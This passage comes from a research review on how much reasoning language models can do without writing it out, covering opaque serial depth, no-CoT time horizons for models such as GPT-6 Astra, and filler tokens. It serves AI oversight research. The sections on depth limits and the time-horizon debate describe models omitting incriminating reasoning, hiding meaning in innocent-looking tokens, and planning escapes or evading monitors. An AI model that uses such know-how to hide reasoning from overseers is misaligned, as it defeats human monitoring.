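In Xu and Sato's experiments, a looped network reached 99.0% accuracy after six rounds at deciding whether a route connects two points in a 32-point graph. Written reasoning reached 88.2% with 32 steps and 100% with 64. Each round recomputes the whole text while each written step adds one token, so comparing rounds with steps does not compare total computation, though Xu and Sato argue that the waiting time is similar. They left Coconut out of this comparison because it was harder to train.

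Written reasoning has an advantage when solving a problem calls for random choices. To estimate how many solutions a large logical formula has, a program can run random trials and count the successes. A model that samples its tokens can do the same in its chain-of-thought. Xu and Sato define latent reasoning as making no random choices between output tokens. They proved that it cannot match written reasoning on some problems of this kind, if a standard conjecture about randomness holds. The advantage comes from the sampling and doesn't depend on whether people can read the result.

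### Counting the steps in a real network

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a network's opaque serial depth, a measure of how much the network can compute out of sight. This is roughly the length of the longest computation between points that people can read.

A network's computation can be described as a circuit of simple operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number, and it counts as one step. The depth of a function is the number of steps on the longest path through the shallowest circuit that computes it. The circuit's size can be at most polynomial in the number of the network's parameters, which rules out a giant table listing the answer to every possible input.

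Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is generally intractable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use the network's own operations as the circuit, which gives an upper bound:

1. Mark the readable points. In an ordinary language model, these are the input and output tokens.
2. Give every operation a depth. A product counts as 1. A sum of k numbers counts as log₂ k, rounded up, because the additions can happen in pairs. Eight numbers become four, then two, then one, which takes three steps.
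3. Trace the computation backwards from each readable point. At every operation, add its own depth to the largest total among its inputs, and stop at the next readable point.
4. Take the largest total.

Their example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a function that turns negative numbers into zero. This takes 2 steps, since the four units work at the same time. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds them up (2) and applies the function (1), which takes 4 steps. The output unit multiplies and adds but doesn't apply the function, so it takes 3 steps. The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

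The same procedure gives much larger bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models. The smallest one examined has a billion parameters and 26 layers, and its bound is 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T, where T is the length of the text in tokens. This comes to 4,490 at the maximum length of about 32,000 tokens. The 27-billion-parameter model has 62 layers and a bound of 11,662 at 128,000 tokens.

Much of the depth comes from adding up long lists of numbers, so these are not thousands of steps of reasoning in the everyday sense. A single lookup in the company example might use a whole layer, which is more than 150 steps in the smaller model.

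Text length has little effect on the depth of a standard transformer. Doubling it adds 8 steps to the smaller Gemma model. In other designs, depth can grow much more with text length, as the formulas in the table show. L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the number of activations at each position and C the number of latent steps. The last column uses the smaller Gemma model's dimensions, with 1,000 latent steps for the third design. Because the formulas leave out constant factors, the results indicate only the scale.

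| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) | about 700 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D | about 360,000 |
| Continuous latent reasoning | L × C × (log T + log D) | about 680,000 |

In a standard transformer, a chain of unreadable computation can pass up through the layers only once before it ends in a token. A recurrent network also passes activations from each position to the next, so the chain can continue along the entire text. With continuous latent reasoning, the chain can return to the first layer after every step and pass through all the layers again. A model with a permanent memory made of activations would have no upper limit on the length of the chain, since it could keep reading, processing and rewriting what it had stored.

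Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are shallower than models that use them all. Their automatic calculator gave a depth of 4,096 for one mixture-of-experts model and 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. Part of this difference comes from the number of layers and the length of the text, since the first model had 28 layers and a text of 512 tokens, while Gemma had 48 layers and a much longer text.

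### Deciding what counts as readable

All these figures assume that tokens are readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose two ways to justify this assumption. One is to test whether the text lets people or other models answer questions about what the model is doing. The other is to look at how the model was trained, since its text is likely to be readable if it learned to write by imitating people and training did not push it strongly towards something else. They expect current reasoning models to pass, but warn that much more reinforcement learning could change that.

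Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, turn the second idea into a stricter rule. A point in the computation counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce material there that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- It can still produce only tokens whose meanings come from that early training, apart from a few markers with a set meaning.
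- Nobody has changed the model to treat those tokens as another kind of data, such as a code for its activations.

Coconut fails the second condition because its activations are not tokens from the original vocabulary. Models that reason with newly invented tokens, or that feed back a blend of several words at once, also fail it.

Developers can check all three conditions before training starts, because the conditions depend only on the model's design, the planned training methods and how the developers intend to run the model. A test of monitorability needs a finished model, and by then the developer has paid for training and has less reason to choose a different design.

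To make this possible, the rule does not count changes that ordinary reinforcement learning makes to the text. Nobody can tell in advance how far such training will change a model's use of words, and Sheffield and colleagues did not want to set a cutoff for the amount of training. A chain-of-thought can therefore become gibberish during training and still count as readable. A low figure means that reasoning has to pass through tokens that started out as ordinary language, whether or not anyone can still understand them.

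Their version also counts steps differently. Each gate can compute any function of two 32-bit values, so one gate can do several small operations. They also pack two 16-bit numbers into one value and do some calculations in parallel. For the smallest Gemma model, this lowers the bound from 4,490 to 1,954, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator gives 5,728. All three figures describe the same network, so they are useful only for comparing models measured in the same way.

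By this count, no open model with an ordinary chain-of-thought has a depth of more than 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues expect the depth of standard transformers to double only every three to four years. A thousand latent steps would multiply this depth by a thousand. The effect of looping depends on the number of rounds. Running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 120 layers once, but a developer can add more rounds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may use loops, according to reports that Sheffield and colleagues cite. In one variant of looping, different rounds share the stored activations that later passes look up, so depth grows with the length of the text.

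The measure can also overstate how much reasoning a model can do before it must write. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese open model, has an unusually high depth because each of its 61 layers repeatedly rescales a small table of numbers. These calculations add 12,200 steps, but each takes in just 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so they clearly cannot hide any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues regard the result as a flaw in their definition.

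### Shortcuts

Every figure so far is an upper bound, because the shallowest circuit for the same computation may be much shallower than the network's own operations, and the trained network may use only a fraction of its depth. Mamba, a recurrent design, illustrates the first reason. It normally passes activations along the text one position at a time, but an equivalent calculation does most of this in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues therefore rate it as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer, and far shallower than the general formula for recurrent networks suggests.

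For an overseer, an upper bound on serial work errs on the safe side, since the network cannot do more than the bound allows. It is harder to know how much serial work a task needs. People may solve a task in ten steps because of how they think, and a network may find a way to do it in fewer.

The question about Ada is such a task. In the first layer, every entry in the list can look up its boss's entry, so that it points two levels up. Repeating the lookup makes the entries point four levels up after the second layer and eight after the third. Meanwhile, the position that produces the answer can use the two-level pointer in the second layer and the eight-level pointer in the fourth. That gets it ten levels above Ada in one pass, without writing anything down. The original estimate of four levels was right for a network that follows one link per layer, but too low for the best use of four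 layers.

A model may not learn such a shortcut in training. The shortcut requires processing everyone in the list to answer a question about one person, and it would not work if the list put people before their bosses, because each position can only use information from earlier ones. A model may also have memorized all or part of the answer. Researchers therefore have to measure what a model can do without writing, because they cannot tell when it must write from its number of layers or the number of steps a person would take.

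Some problems seem to have no such shortcut. One example, from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is a standard mathematical form of planning in which each decision changes the situation for the next one. If widely believed conjectures are true, shallow circuits cannot solve it in general. This gives some support to Korbak and colleagues' argument that a model would have to write out a long plan. But the result applies to the hardest cases as the problem gets larger, and a particular harmful plan may be short, familiar or easy to break into parts.

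### What a depth limit does not guarantee

A model that has to write needs to write only enough to continue. In the first solution to the company question, the path from Ada to the person ten levels up passes through nine people. The model writes two of their names, and the other seven stay in its activations. An overseer can see that the model got from Ada to the first written name, but not the steps in between.

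The text can also omit an entire line of reasoning if the incriminating part is short enough to stay in the activations, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. The depth limit applies to each path through the network separately, so a model that has to write out a long calculation can still leave a short one unwritten.

The tokens also don't have to mean what they appear to mean. The text must carry the intermediate result in a form the network can use in its next pass, but that could be either the boss's name or an innocent-looking word that stands for it. The opaque serial depth is the same in both cases. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that transformers can in theory hide computation in ordinary text undetectably, and they expect that training a model to do this would eventually succeed.

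## How much models do without writing

A network's depth limits how much reasoning it can do internally. Researchers test how much a trained model actually does by stopping it from writing out its steps and seeing which problems it still solves.

### Blocking the written steps

With some models, a programmer can write the first words of the reply. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) started the reply with "Answer:" so that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could not write out steps before its answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reasons by default, and the company has no plans to let users turn this off, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Testers can only request a direct answer and then check how many hidden reasoning tokens OpenAI's service reports.

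A model's accuracy depends on how hard the questions are, so researchers relate it to how long people need to answer them. Greenblatt collected 907 mostly easy competition problems and had Opus 4.5 estimate how many minutes each would take a typical AIME qualifier. When the prompt repeated the problem five times, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems estimated to take three to four minutes without writing out its reasoning. It correctly calculated how many ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs (105), but failed to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11 (there are eight).

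The no-CoT time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time without a chain-of-thought. Researchers find it by fitting a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

Here t is the time people need for a task, h is the horizon, and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If s is small, the curve is nearly flat, and a small change in the data can change the estimate of h a lot.

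### The estimate for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and 1 hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate for the earlier GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes, with a 95% interval from under a minute to just over an hour. The tests came from *Think Fast*, a June 2026 paper in which the same researchers predicted that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

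Of the 37 benchmarks, 31 have single-token answers and six require longer output. Astra was instructed to "Emit the final answer as the very first token of your reply", and OpenAI's service reported no hidden reasoning tokens. GPT-5.5 had received different instructions, so the prompt could account for a little of the difference between the models.

The curve fitted to the 31 short-answer benchmarks gave Astra a horizon of 2.5 hours, with s at only 0.276. On that curve, Astra would solve 80% of tasks that take people one minute and 33% of tasks that take them 32 hours. The curve is so flat because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks but did badly on several whose tasks take people little time. The suite also had too few long tasks to show where Astra's success rate would fall. Resampling the data gave an interval for the horizon that started at 13 minutes and had no upper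 limit.

They therefore added ten invented benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the horizon to 18.7 minutes. They chose ten to balance the ten benchmarks on which Astra had scored nearly the maximum, and they also tried other numbers. In the table, the shortest invented tasks take two hours. The middle estimate there is the median over the resampled data, which differs somewhat from a single fit.

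| Invented benchmarks | Middle estimate of the horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no limit |
| 1 | 1.1 hours | 9.3 minutes to 219 hours |
| 3 | 39 minutes | 9.4 minutes to 4.9 hours |
| 10 | 21 minutes | 7.7 to 57 minutes |
| 20 | 16 minutes | 6.8 to 37 minutes |

A commenter on the post asked what justified the zeros, since the curve fitted to the real data predicts that Astra would solve about half of two-hour tasks. The reply was that the curve is not very informative when a model gets nearly everything right, and that a model that fails at short sudokus would surely fail at some much longer tasks, though the method was "not super principled". According to another comment, Astra might well solve half of any new tasks in the two-to-four-hour range. On that view, Astra has no well-defined horizon, and if it had one, we could say only that it would probably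 be above 8 minutes.

The critics have the stronger argument about the upper end of the interval. Astra would no doubt fail some long benchmarks, but a real collection would presumably also include long versions of the tasks it does well on, and the invented collection has none. In the table, the upper end depends almost entirely on how many benchmarks the researchers invent, while the lower end barely changes.

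Other figures depend less on the invented data. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra scored near the maximum on gives 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because it discards Astra's best results. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested only competition mathematics. According to OpenAI, the institute estimated 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The length of task that Astra can solve 80% of the time is 1 minute without the invented benchmarks and 1.5 minutes with them.

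Commenters also disagreed about what such a horizon means for safety. One pointed out that four minutes is plenty of time for a person to wonder whether to escape and think of harmless-looking ways to explore the options, and that a model on a long task could do this repeatedly. Another thought 15 to 60 minutes was too little for serious long-term planning or for evading good monitors, if AI companies are competent and the measurements are genuine. Neither commenter can settle the disagreement from these benchmarks, which mostly contain questions and puzzles. Astra's results also vary so much between tasks that its planning horizon could be very different from the average.

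### Ten lookups and a KenKen

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, but the size of the improvement varied greatly.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (finding the rule behind a pattern) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
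| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen | 3% | 15% |

In the lookup benchmark, each answer tells the model what to look up next, as in the question about Ada's bosses. Astra made no mistakes on chains of up to ten lookups. This does not prove that it did the lookups one after another, because a network can complete ten lookups in four layers if it works on the whole list at once.

A KenKen is a grid in which no number may repeat in a row or column, and the numbers in each marked group of cells must produce a given result, for example by adding or multiplying. People usually solve one by ruling out possibilities, and each number they fill in narrows the options for the next. This kind of search may have no shortcut, though nobody has traced what Astra does when it fails. Astra's estimated horizon on KenKen is 15 to 32 seconds, depending on how it is calculated, so "15 to 40 minutes" is a poor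 guide to what it can do on any particular task.

### Combining remembered facts

Suppose a model is asked which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. It has to recall that he died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Doing so without writing down 86 is called latent multi-hop reasoning, and each fact is one hop.

A model may also get such a question right without using the intermediate fact. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "the United States" because her name often appears near it, or because it is a common answer. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in the training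 text. Pan and colleagues report that removing such shortcuts cut models' performance to little more than a third.

Another precaution is to train models on made-up facts, as Balesni and colleagues (2024) did with GPT-4o and other models in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. The models could not combine two made-up facts, but they could sometimes combine a made-up fact with a real one. So the failure may have come more from how the models learned the new facts than from a general inability to take two steps.

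Researchers have also traced intermediate facts inside networks, such as Stevie Wonder's name when the prompt is "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'". Biran and colleagues (2024), as described by Pan and colleagues, found that many wrong answers arose because the network identified the intermediate fact too late, when few layers remained for the second step (here, finding his mother). Biran and colleagues copied activations from a later layer back to an earlier one and reran the rest of the computation. This corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers, according to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026). In those cases, the networks had apparently stored both facts needed for the answer.

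More recent models do much better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) wrote questions with so many possible answers that always guessing the most common one would succeed less than 5% of the time. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions correctly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 46% and 18%, rising to 60% and 34% when the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

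Recalling the facts is a large part of the difficulty. When Greenblatt put tables of the facts in the prompt and repeated them along with the question, Opus 4.5 made no mistakes on two-hop or three-hop questions and got more than 75% of four-hop questions right. Astra's perfect score on ten lookups therefore does not mean that it could chain ten facts from memory.

### Filler tokens

The numbers from 1 to 300 in Gemini's prompt are filler tokens, which are irrelevant text placed between the question and the answer. Early models gained nothing from filler. A row of dots did not help in Wei and colleagues' experiments, and *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reports the same for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5. The paper also shows that filler can help small networks as much as a chain-of-thought on certain tasks, but only if they are specially trained to use it.

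Later models can use filler without such training. Claude 3 Opus was the first model in which Greenblatt found a measurable gain. On the 907 competition problems, counting to 300 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%. Dots, meaningless Latin, and repeating the question worked about as well.

Astra gained more from filler. Without it, Astra solved 77.1% of the problems in a competition mathematics benchmark. Counting to 10 raised that score by 2.1 percentage points, counting to 100 by 9.5, counting to 500 by 12.4 and counting to 1,000 by 11.6. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* also reports that counting to 10 lowered the score by 14.2 points on a benchmark of strategic questions with numerical answers.

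Filler after the question can help because every extra token gives the network another position at which to run all its layers. These positions can process the question, and the position that produces the answer can use what they computed. Filler before the question should not help, because those positions have no access to later tokens, and Brauer and colleagues confirmed that it doesn't.

All this extra computation runs in parallel. A dot is the same whatever the network has computed, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer as a written name can. Five hundred dots let the network do more computations at once, but they add almost nothing to the longest chain of steps it can complete.

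Filler nearly doubled Gemini's score on three-hop questions, even though each hop depends on the one before. Presumably the network already had enough layers for three hops, and the extra positions gave it more chances to retrieve each fact in time.

Brauer and colleagues looked for the intermediate results in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One of their questions asks for the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, 74 + 6. They ran the activations at each filler position through the network's final step, which turns activations into scores for tokens, and checked which number scored highest. On questions like this, the first number tended to appear early in the filler, the second later, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers still appeared but the sum did not.

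Filler might also help simply by signaling to the model that the question is hard. To test whether the model uses what it computes at the filler positions, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They replaced the stored activations at those positions for one question with those from the other. On average, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. So the filler positions carry information about the particular question.

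When the model solved systems of equations with 25 dots as filler, the intermediate values were spread over many positions, but they appeared across the layers in the same order as without filler. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. This fits the idea that filler allows more computation in parallel but doesn't add sequential steps, although Brauer and colleagues compared the patterns only by eye and only for this task.

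An overseer learns nothing from reading the dots but can learn more from the activations. Brauer and colleagues had a second language model interpret the tokens that the activations pointed to. Without seeing the question, it identified the intermediate values in 82–94% of the cases where the answer was correct. The tasks had intermediate results that can be named, such as a number or a city, and the models tested were not trying to hide anything.

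### Memorized answers and unused abilities

A model that has seen a problem and its answer in training can recall the answer without reasoning. Greenblatt rejected several well-known sets of competition problems for this reason. Opus 4.5 solved 80–90% of the problems in those sets with no written steps and did as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones, which suggests it had memorized the answers. On the 907 problems Greenblatt used instead, accuracy fell steadily with difficulty.

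Astra's competition mathematics benchmark appears to be the same collection, but a check on Opus 4.5 does not rule out that a newer model has seen the answers. Astra's accuracy still falls as the problems get longer, which is evidence that it has not memorized the whole set. The UK AI Security Institute warns that memorized problems may have inflated its estimate of 30.9 minutes. Newly generated chains of lookups avoid this problem, but good performance on them is only weak evidence of mathematical ability.

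Testers also depend on companies to report hidden reasoning correctly. Greenblatt used Gemini 3 Pro through another company's service and thought there was a small chance that the model had sometimes reasoned in text the service didn't pass on. For Astra, the evidence about hidden reasoning is OpenAI's own token count.

The tests can also underestimate a model. Astra's main estimate does not include filler, which would have raised its mathematics score to 89.5%. The researchers also did not try every way of prompting it, and a low score may mean only that nobody has found the right prompt.

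Even an accurate no-CoT score measures only what a model can do without writing. OpenAI found that when writing is allowed, Astra produces shorter chains of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and more often leaves them empty or nearly so, as we would expect if it does more of the work internally. But when Astra writes out steps for a problem it could have answered directly, we can't tell from its no-CoT score whether it used those steps or had already found the answer. Brauer and colleagues studied models that were not reasoning in words, and leave open whether training a model to write out its reasoning changes what it does internally while it writes.

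## What prompts a model to write its reasoning out

A model may write out its steps because it needs them or because it usually does. To tell which, researchers can compare what a model does when it is free to write with how well it does when it can't. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters.

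### Asking for a direct answer and forcing one

Each model answered the same questions under three conditions, with any built-in reasoning mode switched off:

- **Chain-of-thought:** the prompt told the model to think step by step.
- **Requested answer:** the prompt asked for only the final answer, without any working, but nothing stopped the model from writing more.
- **Forced answer:** the prompt was the same as for a requested answer, but the researchers wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut the model off after at most 16 more tokens.

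One problem is to find what number to multiply 10 by to get the same result as dividing it by 2/3. When asked for only the answer, one of the Qwen models first explained that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal and then gave 3/2, using 84 tokens in all. When forced to answer directly, it wrote 10 × 3/2, the whole calculation instead of just the multiplier. With a chain-of-thought, it answered correctly in 218 tokens.

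The question sets were GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (competition mathematics), BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language puzzles) and HotpotQA, which requires the model to combine facts from Wikipedia passages in the prompt. Forced answers on HotpotQA could be up to 64 tokens long because some of its answers are long names. Small changes in a prompt's layout or phrasing can change a model's accuracy, so Ariel and colleagues repeated every condition with 24 randomly drawn prompt templates and averaged the results.

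They counted a requested answer as long if it ran past 16 tokens. Because a long answer may contain no reasoning, they also had a language model check 2,525 of the requested answers for at least one step, such as a calculation or a deduction, that the question did not already state. Two people labelled 150 of these answers and agreed with the judging model about as often as with each other.

| Question set | Requested answers that were long | Long answers that contained reasoning | Median gain from chain-of-thought over forced answers |
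|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43% | 63% | 59.0 points |
| MATH-500 | 43% | 68% | 43.6 points |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 32% | 44% | 23.7 points |
| HotpotQA | 37% | 20% | 0.7 points |

Most of the other long answers only added text, for example by restating the question. At most 1% of short answers contained a reasoning step. Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of all requested answers in which the models reasoned despite being told not to, which was about 27% on GSM8K, 29% on MATH-500, 14% on BIG-Bench Hard and 7% on HotpotQA.

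### Difficulty, wording and examples

Ariel and colleagues scored a question's difficulty for a model by how often the other models got it wrong when forced to answer. Each additional 10 points of difficulty multiplied the odds of a long answer (the chance of a long answer divided by the chance of a short one) by 1.11 on both mathematics sets and by 1.07 on BIG-Bench Hard. At the 1.11 rate, a model that writes at length on 40% of questions of a certain difficulty would do so on about 53% of questions that are 50 points harder.

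So difficulty has only a small effect on how much models write, and on MATH-500 the effect was positive in only 22 of the 29 models. Because the difficulty score is based on other models' failures, the result shows that models write more on questions that are hard for models in general, but not necessarily on those they would themselves get wrong without writing.

The wording of the request had a larger effect. With no instruction about working, the models gave a long answer to almost every GSM8K question. When the prompt ended with "Do not show any working under any circumstances", they still answered at length a third of the time. Forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% across the six wordings that Ariel and colleagues tried, so the wording didn't change what the models could do without writing. Some models wrote much more under some wordings than others, and on requested answers,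 each of these models was more accurate under the wordings that made it write more.

Examples were more effective than any instruction at stopping models from writing out their reasoning. When Ariel and colleagues put five solved questions into the prompt, each with only its answer, the share of long answers on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. This made many models less accurate when they were free to write. Accuracy in that setting fell by 5.7 points on average, because models that had been working out the answer in writing now copied the answer-only format. The same examples raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points when models couldn't write out their reasoning.

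### The form of the answer

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking Inertia* that the kind of answer a question calls for can also prompt a model to write its reasoning out. They tested six models on two sets each of yes/no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and had a judge model look for written inference. The first results column in the table covers models that had only their reasoning mode turned off, or in some cases down. The second covers the same models when the prompt also asked for the answer "directly without any reasoning". The last column shows how much accuracy four of the models lost when the researchers began the answer for them.

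| Type of question | Written inference, reasoning mode off | Written inference, also told not to reason | Accuracy lost when the answer was begun for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 5% | 0.1% | 9 points |
| Multiple choice | 46% | 5% | 18 points |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62% | 51 points |

The models wrote out the most reasoning where leaving it out would have hurt their accuracy most. On open-ended questions, even instructing them not to reason lowered accuracy by about 15 points on average.

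However, all the open-ended questions in this comparison were mathematics problems, so either the subject or the format could explain the pattern. Lei and colleagues therefore rewrote multiple-choice questions with numerical answers in the other two formats and tested one model, Qwen3-32B, on all three versions. It wrote out inference on 37% of the yes/no versions, 87% of the multiple-choice versions and 90% of the open-ended versions. The format matters, but mainly for yes/no questions. Most of the gap between multiple-choice and open-ended questions in the table probably comes from the subject.

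A yes/no question can require the same calculation as its open-ended version. For example, one question gives the diagonal of a rectangle twice as long as it is wide and asks whether its area is 50. The model has to calculate the area to be sure of the answer. It answered 79% of the yes/no versions correctly, about the same as for the multiple-choice versions, even though guessing succeeds much more often with only two options. The model may therefore have skipped some calculations that it needed.

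Subject also makes a difference when the format stays the same. On four-choice questions, Qwen3-32B wrote out inference for 4% of humanities questions and 60% of science and mathematics questions. It got 72% of the humanities questions right, compared with 91% of the science and mathematics questions. These results can still be consistent with a model writing more when a question is hard, because the science and mathematics accuracy already includes whatever the model gained by writing. Questions can also be hard in different ways. Working through steps helps with a long calculation, but it will rarely tell a model who wrote a treatise if the model doesn't already know.

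### Correcting for reasoning nobody asked for

If a model writes out its reasoning even when asked for a direct answer, comparing that answer with its chain-of-thought answer underestimates how much it needs to write its reasoning out. Ariel and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 published comparisons of this kind they examined had let the model write as it chose.

Comparing chain-of-thought with requested answers can greatly understate how much a model gains from writing out its reasoning. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was the most accurate model the researchers tested on both mathematics sets. On 398 MATH-500 questions with its reasoning mode off, chain-of-thought improved on forced answers by 16.0 points but on requested answers by only 2.7. Of the requested answers, 79% were long, and every long answer from this model that the judge read contained reasoning.

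Ariel and colleagues propose a correction that requires only counting the long answers. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as answers with a chain-of-thought, and short ones as accurate as forced answers. Chain-of-thought can then improve only the short ones. If w is the share of long answers,

gain over requested answers = (1 − w) × gain over forced answers

For Qwen4-Max, this gives (1 − 0.79) × 16.0, or about 3.4 points. The measured gain was 2.7, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 3.9, so long answers account for nearly all of the difference between the two measurements.

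The two assumptions are only roughly true. On MATH-500, the 29 models were correct 38.0% of the time when their requested answers were long. On the same questions, they were correct 46.9% of the time with a chain-of-thought and 17.7% of the time with forced answers.

To test the correction more widely, Ariel and colleagues compared every pair of models and asked which gained more from chain-of-thought. On MATH-500, 84 of 406 pairs changed order depending on whether gains were measured over forced or requested answers. The correction reduced this to 24. On GSM8K it reduced the number only from 83 to 48. Many answers there were just over the 16-token limit above which answers counted as long, and raising the limit to 32 reduced the number to 21. On BIG-Bench Hard the correction worked only when the scoring also accepted correct answers in the wrong format. On HotpotQA it didn't work, because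 most long answers contained no reasoning and chain-of-thought added so little that small errors were enough to reorder the models.

Forcing an answer by starting the model's reply can evidently change that answer for reasons unrelated to written reasoning. One Qwen model rarely wrote out any working when asked for only the answer, yet its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.2% to 50.7% when the researchers began its reply.

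### Which tasks gain from writing

In 2024, Sprague and colleagues argued that chain-of-thought helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning. Ariel and colleagues tested this claim on newer models using BIG-Bench Hard, which contains symbolic tasks, solved by following a procedure, and language tasks. Chain-of-thought raised accuracy more on the symbolic tasks than on the language tasks, by 14.5 points when compared with requested answers and 18.2 points when compared with forced answers. The claim therefore holds for newer models too, and the older comparison with requested answers understates the difference.

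In the four question sets, models wrote out their reasoning without being asked far more often on mathematics, where doing so helped a great deal, than on HotpotQA, where it hardly helped. Models may have some way of recognizing when writing helps. They could also produce this pattern by imitating what they have read, because people tend to show their working in mathematics but not when they name an actor.

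### Where the habit comes from

A language model first learns to predict the next token in text written mostly by people. Textbooks and exam solutions usually show the working between the problem and the answer, so working is a likely continuation of a mathematics problem. This would explain why models write out their steps when the prompt doesn't mention working, and why including five bare answers in the prompt suppresses the habit so well. Such a prompt looks like an answer key, which doesn't include working.

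Reinforcement learning can then strengthen the habit. Suppose a model tries a hard problem 100 times, writing out its steps in half of the attempts. If it gets 40 right with written steps and 10 right without them, 80% of the rewarded attempts contain written steps. Training makes such attempts more likely, even though the reward depends only on the answer. On an easy problem where both methods nearly always succeed, the reward is about the same either way, so training doesn't discourage the model from writing out its steps. If the model doesn't distinguish well between hard and easy problems, the habit it learns on hard ones will carry over to easy ones.

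This may be why R1-Zero's responses grew longer without any reward for length. OpenAI says that during reinforcement learning, its models also learn to try different strategies and recognize mistakes.

But that kind of training cannot be the only source of the habit. Meta released its Llama 3.1 models in July 2024, before OpenAI introduced o1. When asked for only the answer to GSM8K questions, the 8-billion-parameter model still wrote at length 27% of the time, and the 70-billion-parameter model did so 41% of the time. The larger model's long answers raised its accuracy by 24 points compared with forced answers, so they must have contained real reasoning.

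Some newer models write their reasoning out less often. Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, gave long answers to only 0.3% of GSM8K questions and 11% of MATH-500 questions, and a Qwen3.5 model with 125 billion parameters gave them to less than 1% of the questions in each set. Presumably their training put more weight on following instructions about answer format. Nobody in these studies trained otherwise identical models with and without worked solutions, or with and without reinforcement learning, so the evidence doesn't show how much each contributes.

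### How much current models write

Models that write out their reasoning differ in how many steps they include. In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared the written reasoning of four frontier models on 80 competition mathematics problems. They measured how much each model wrote by dividing its reasoning into units of work on a particular step, counting each return to an earlier step as a new unit.

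| Model | Problems solved | Median units of written work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85% | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81% | 136 |

The models went through a similar number of stages to reach an answer and divided their text in similar proportions between activities such as planning, calculating and checking. Astra wrote less mainly because it tried fewer alternatives and backtracked less often.

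Astra also left out intermediate operations. Three of the models had to check that 420,261 divided by 101 is 4,161. Claude Opus 4.8 split the multiplication into 404,000 and 16,261 and added them. GPT-5.6 Sol added 416,100 and 4,161. Astra wrote only the result and "yes". When subtracting one equation from another, Opus and Sol wrote out the expanded expression before factoring it, while Astra wrote only the factored form. Luo and colleagues compare this to a person practiced in mental arithmetic, who no longer writes down every step of a familiar calculation.

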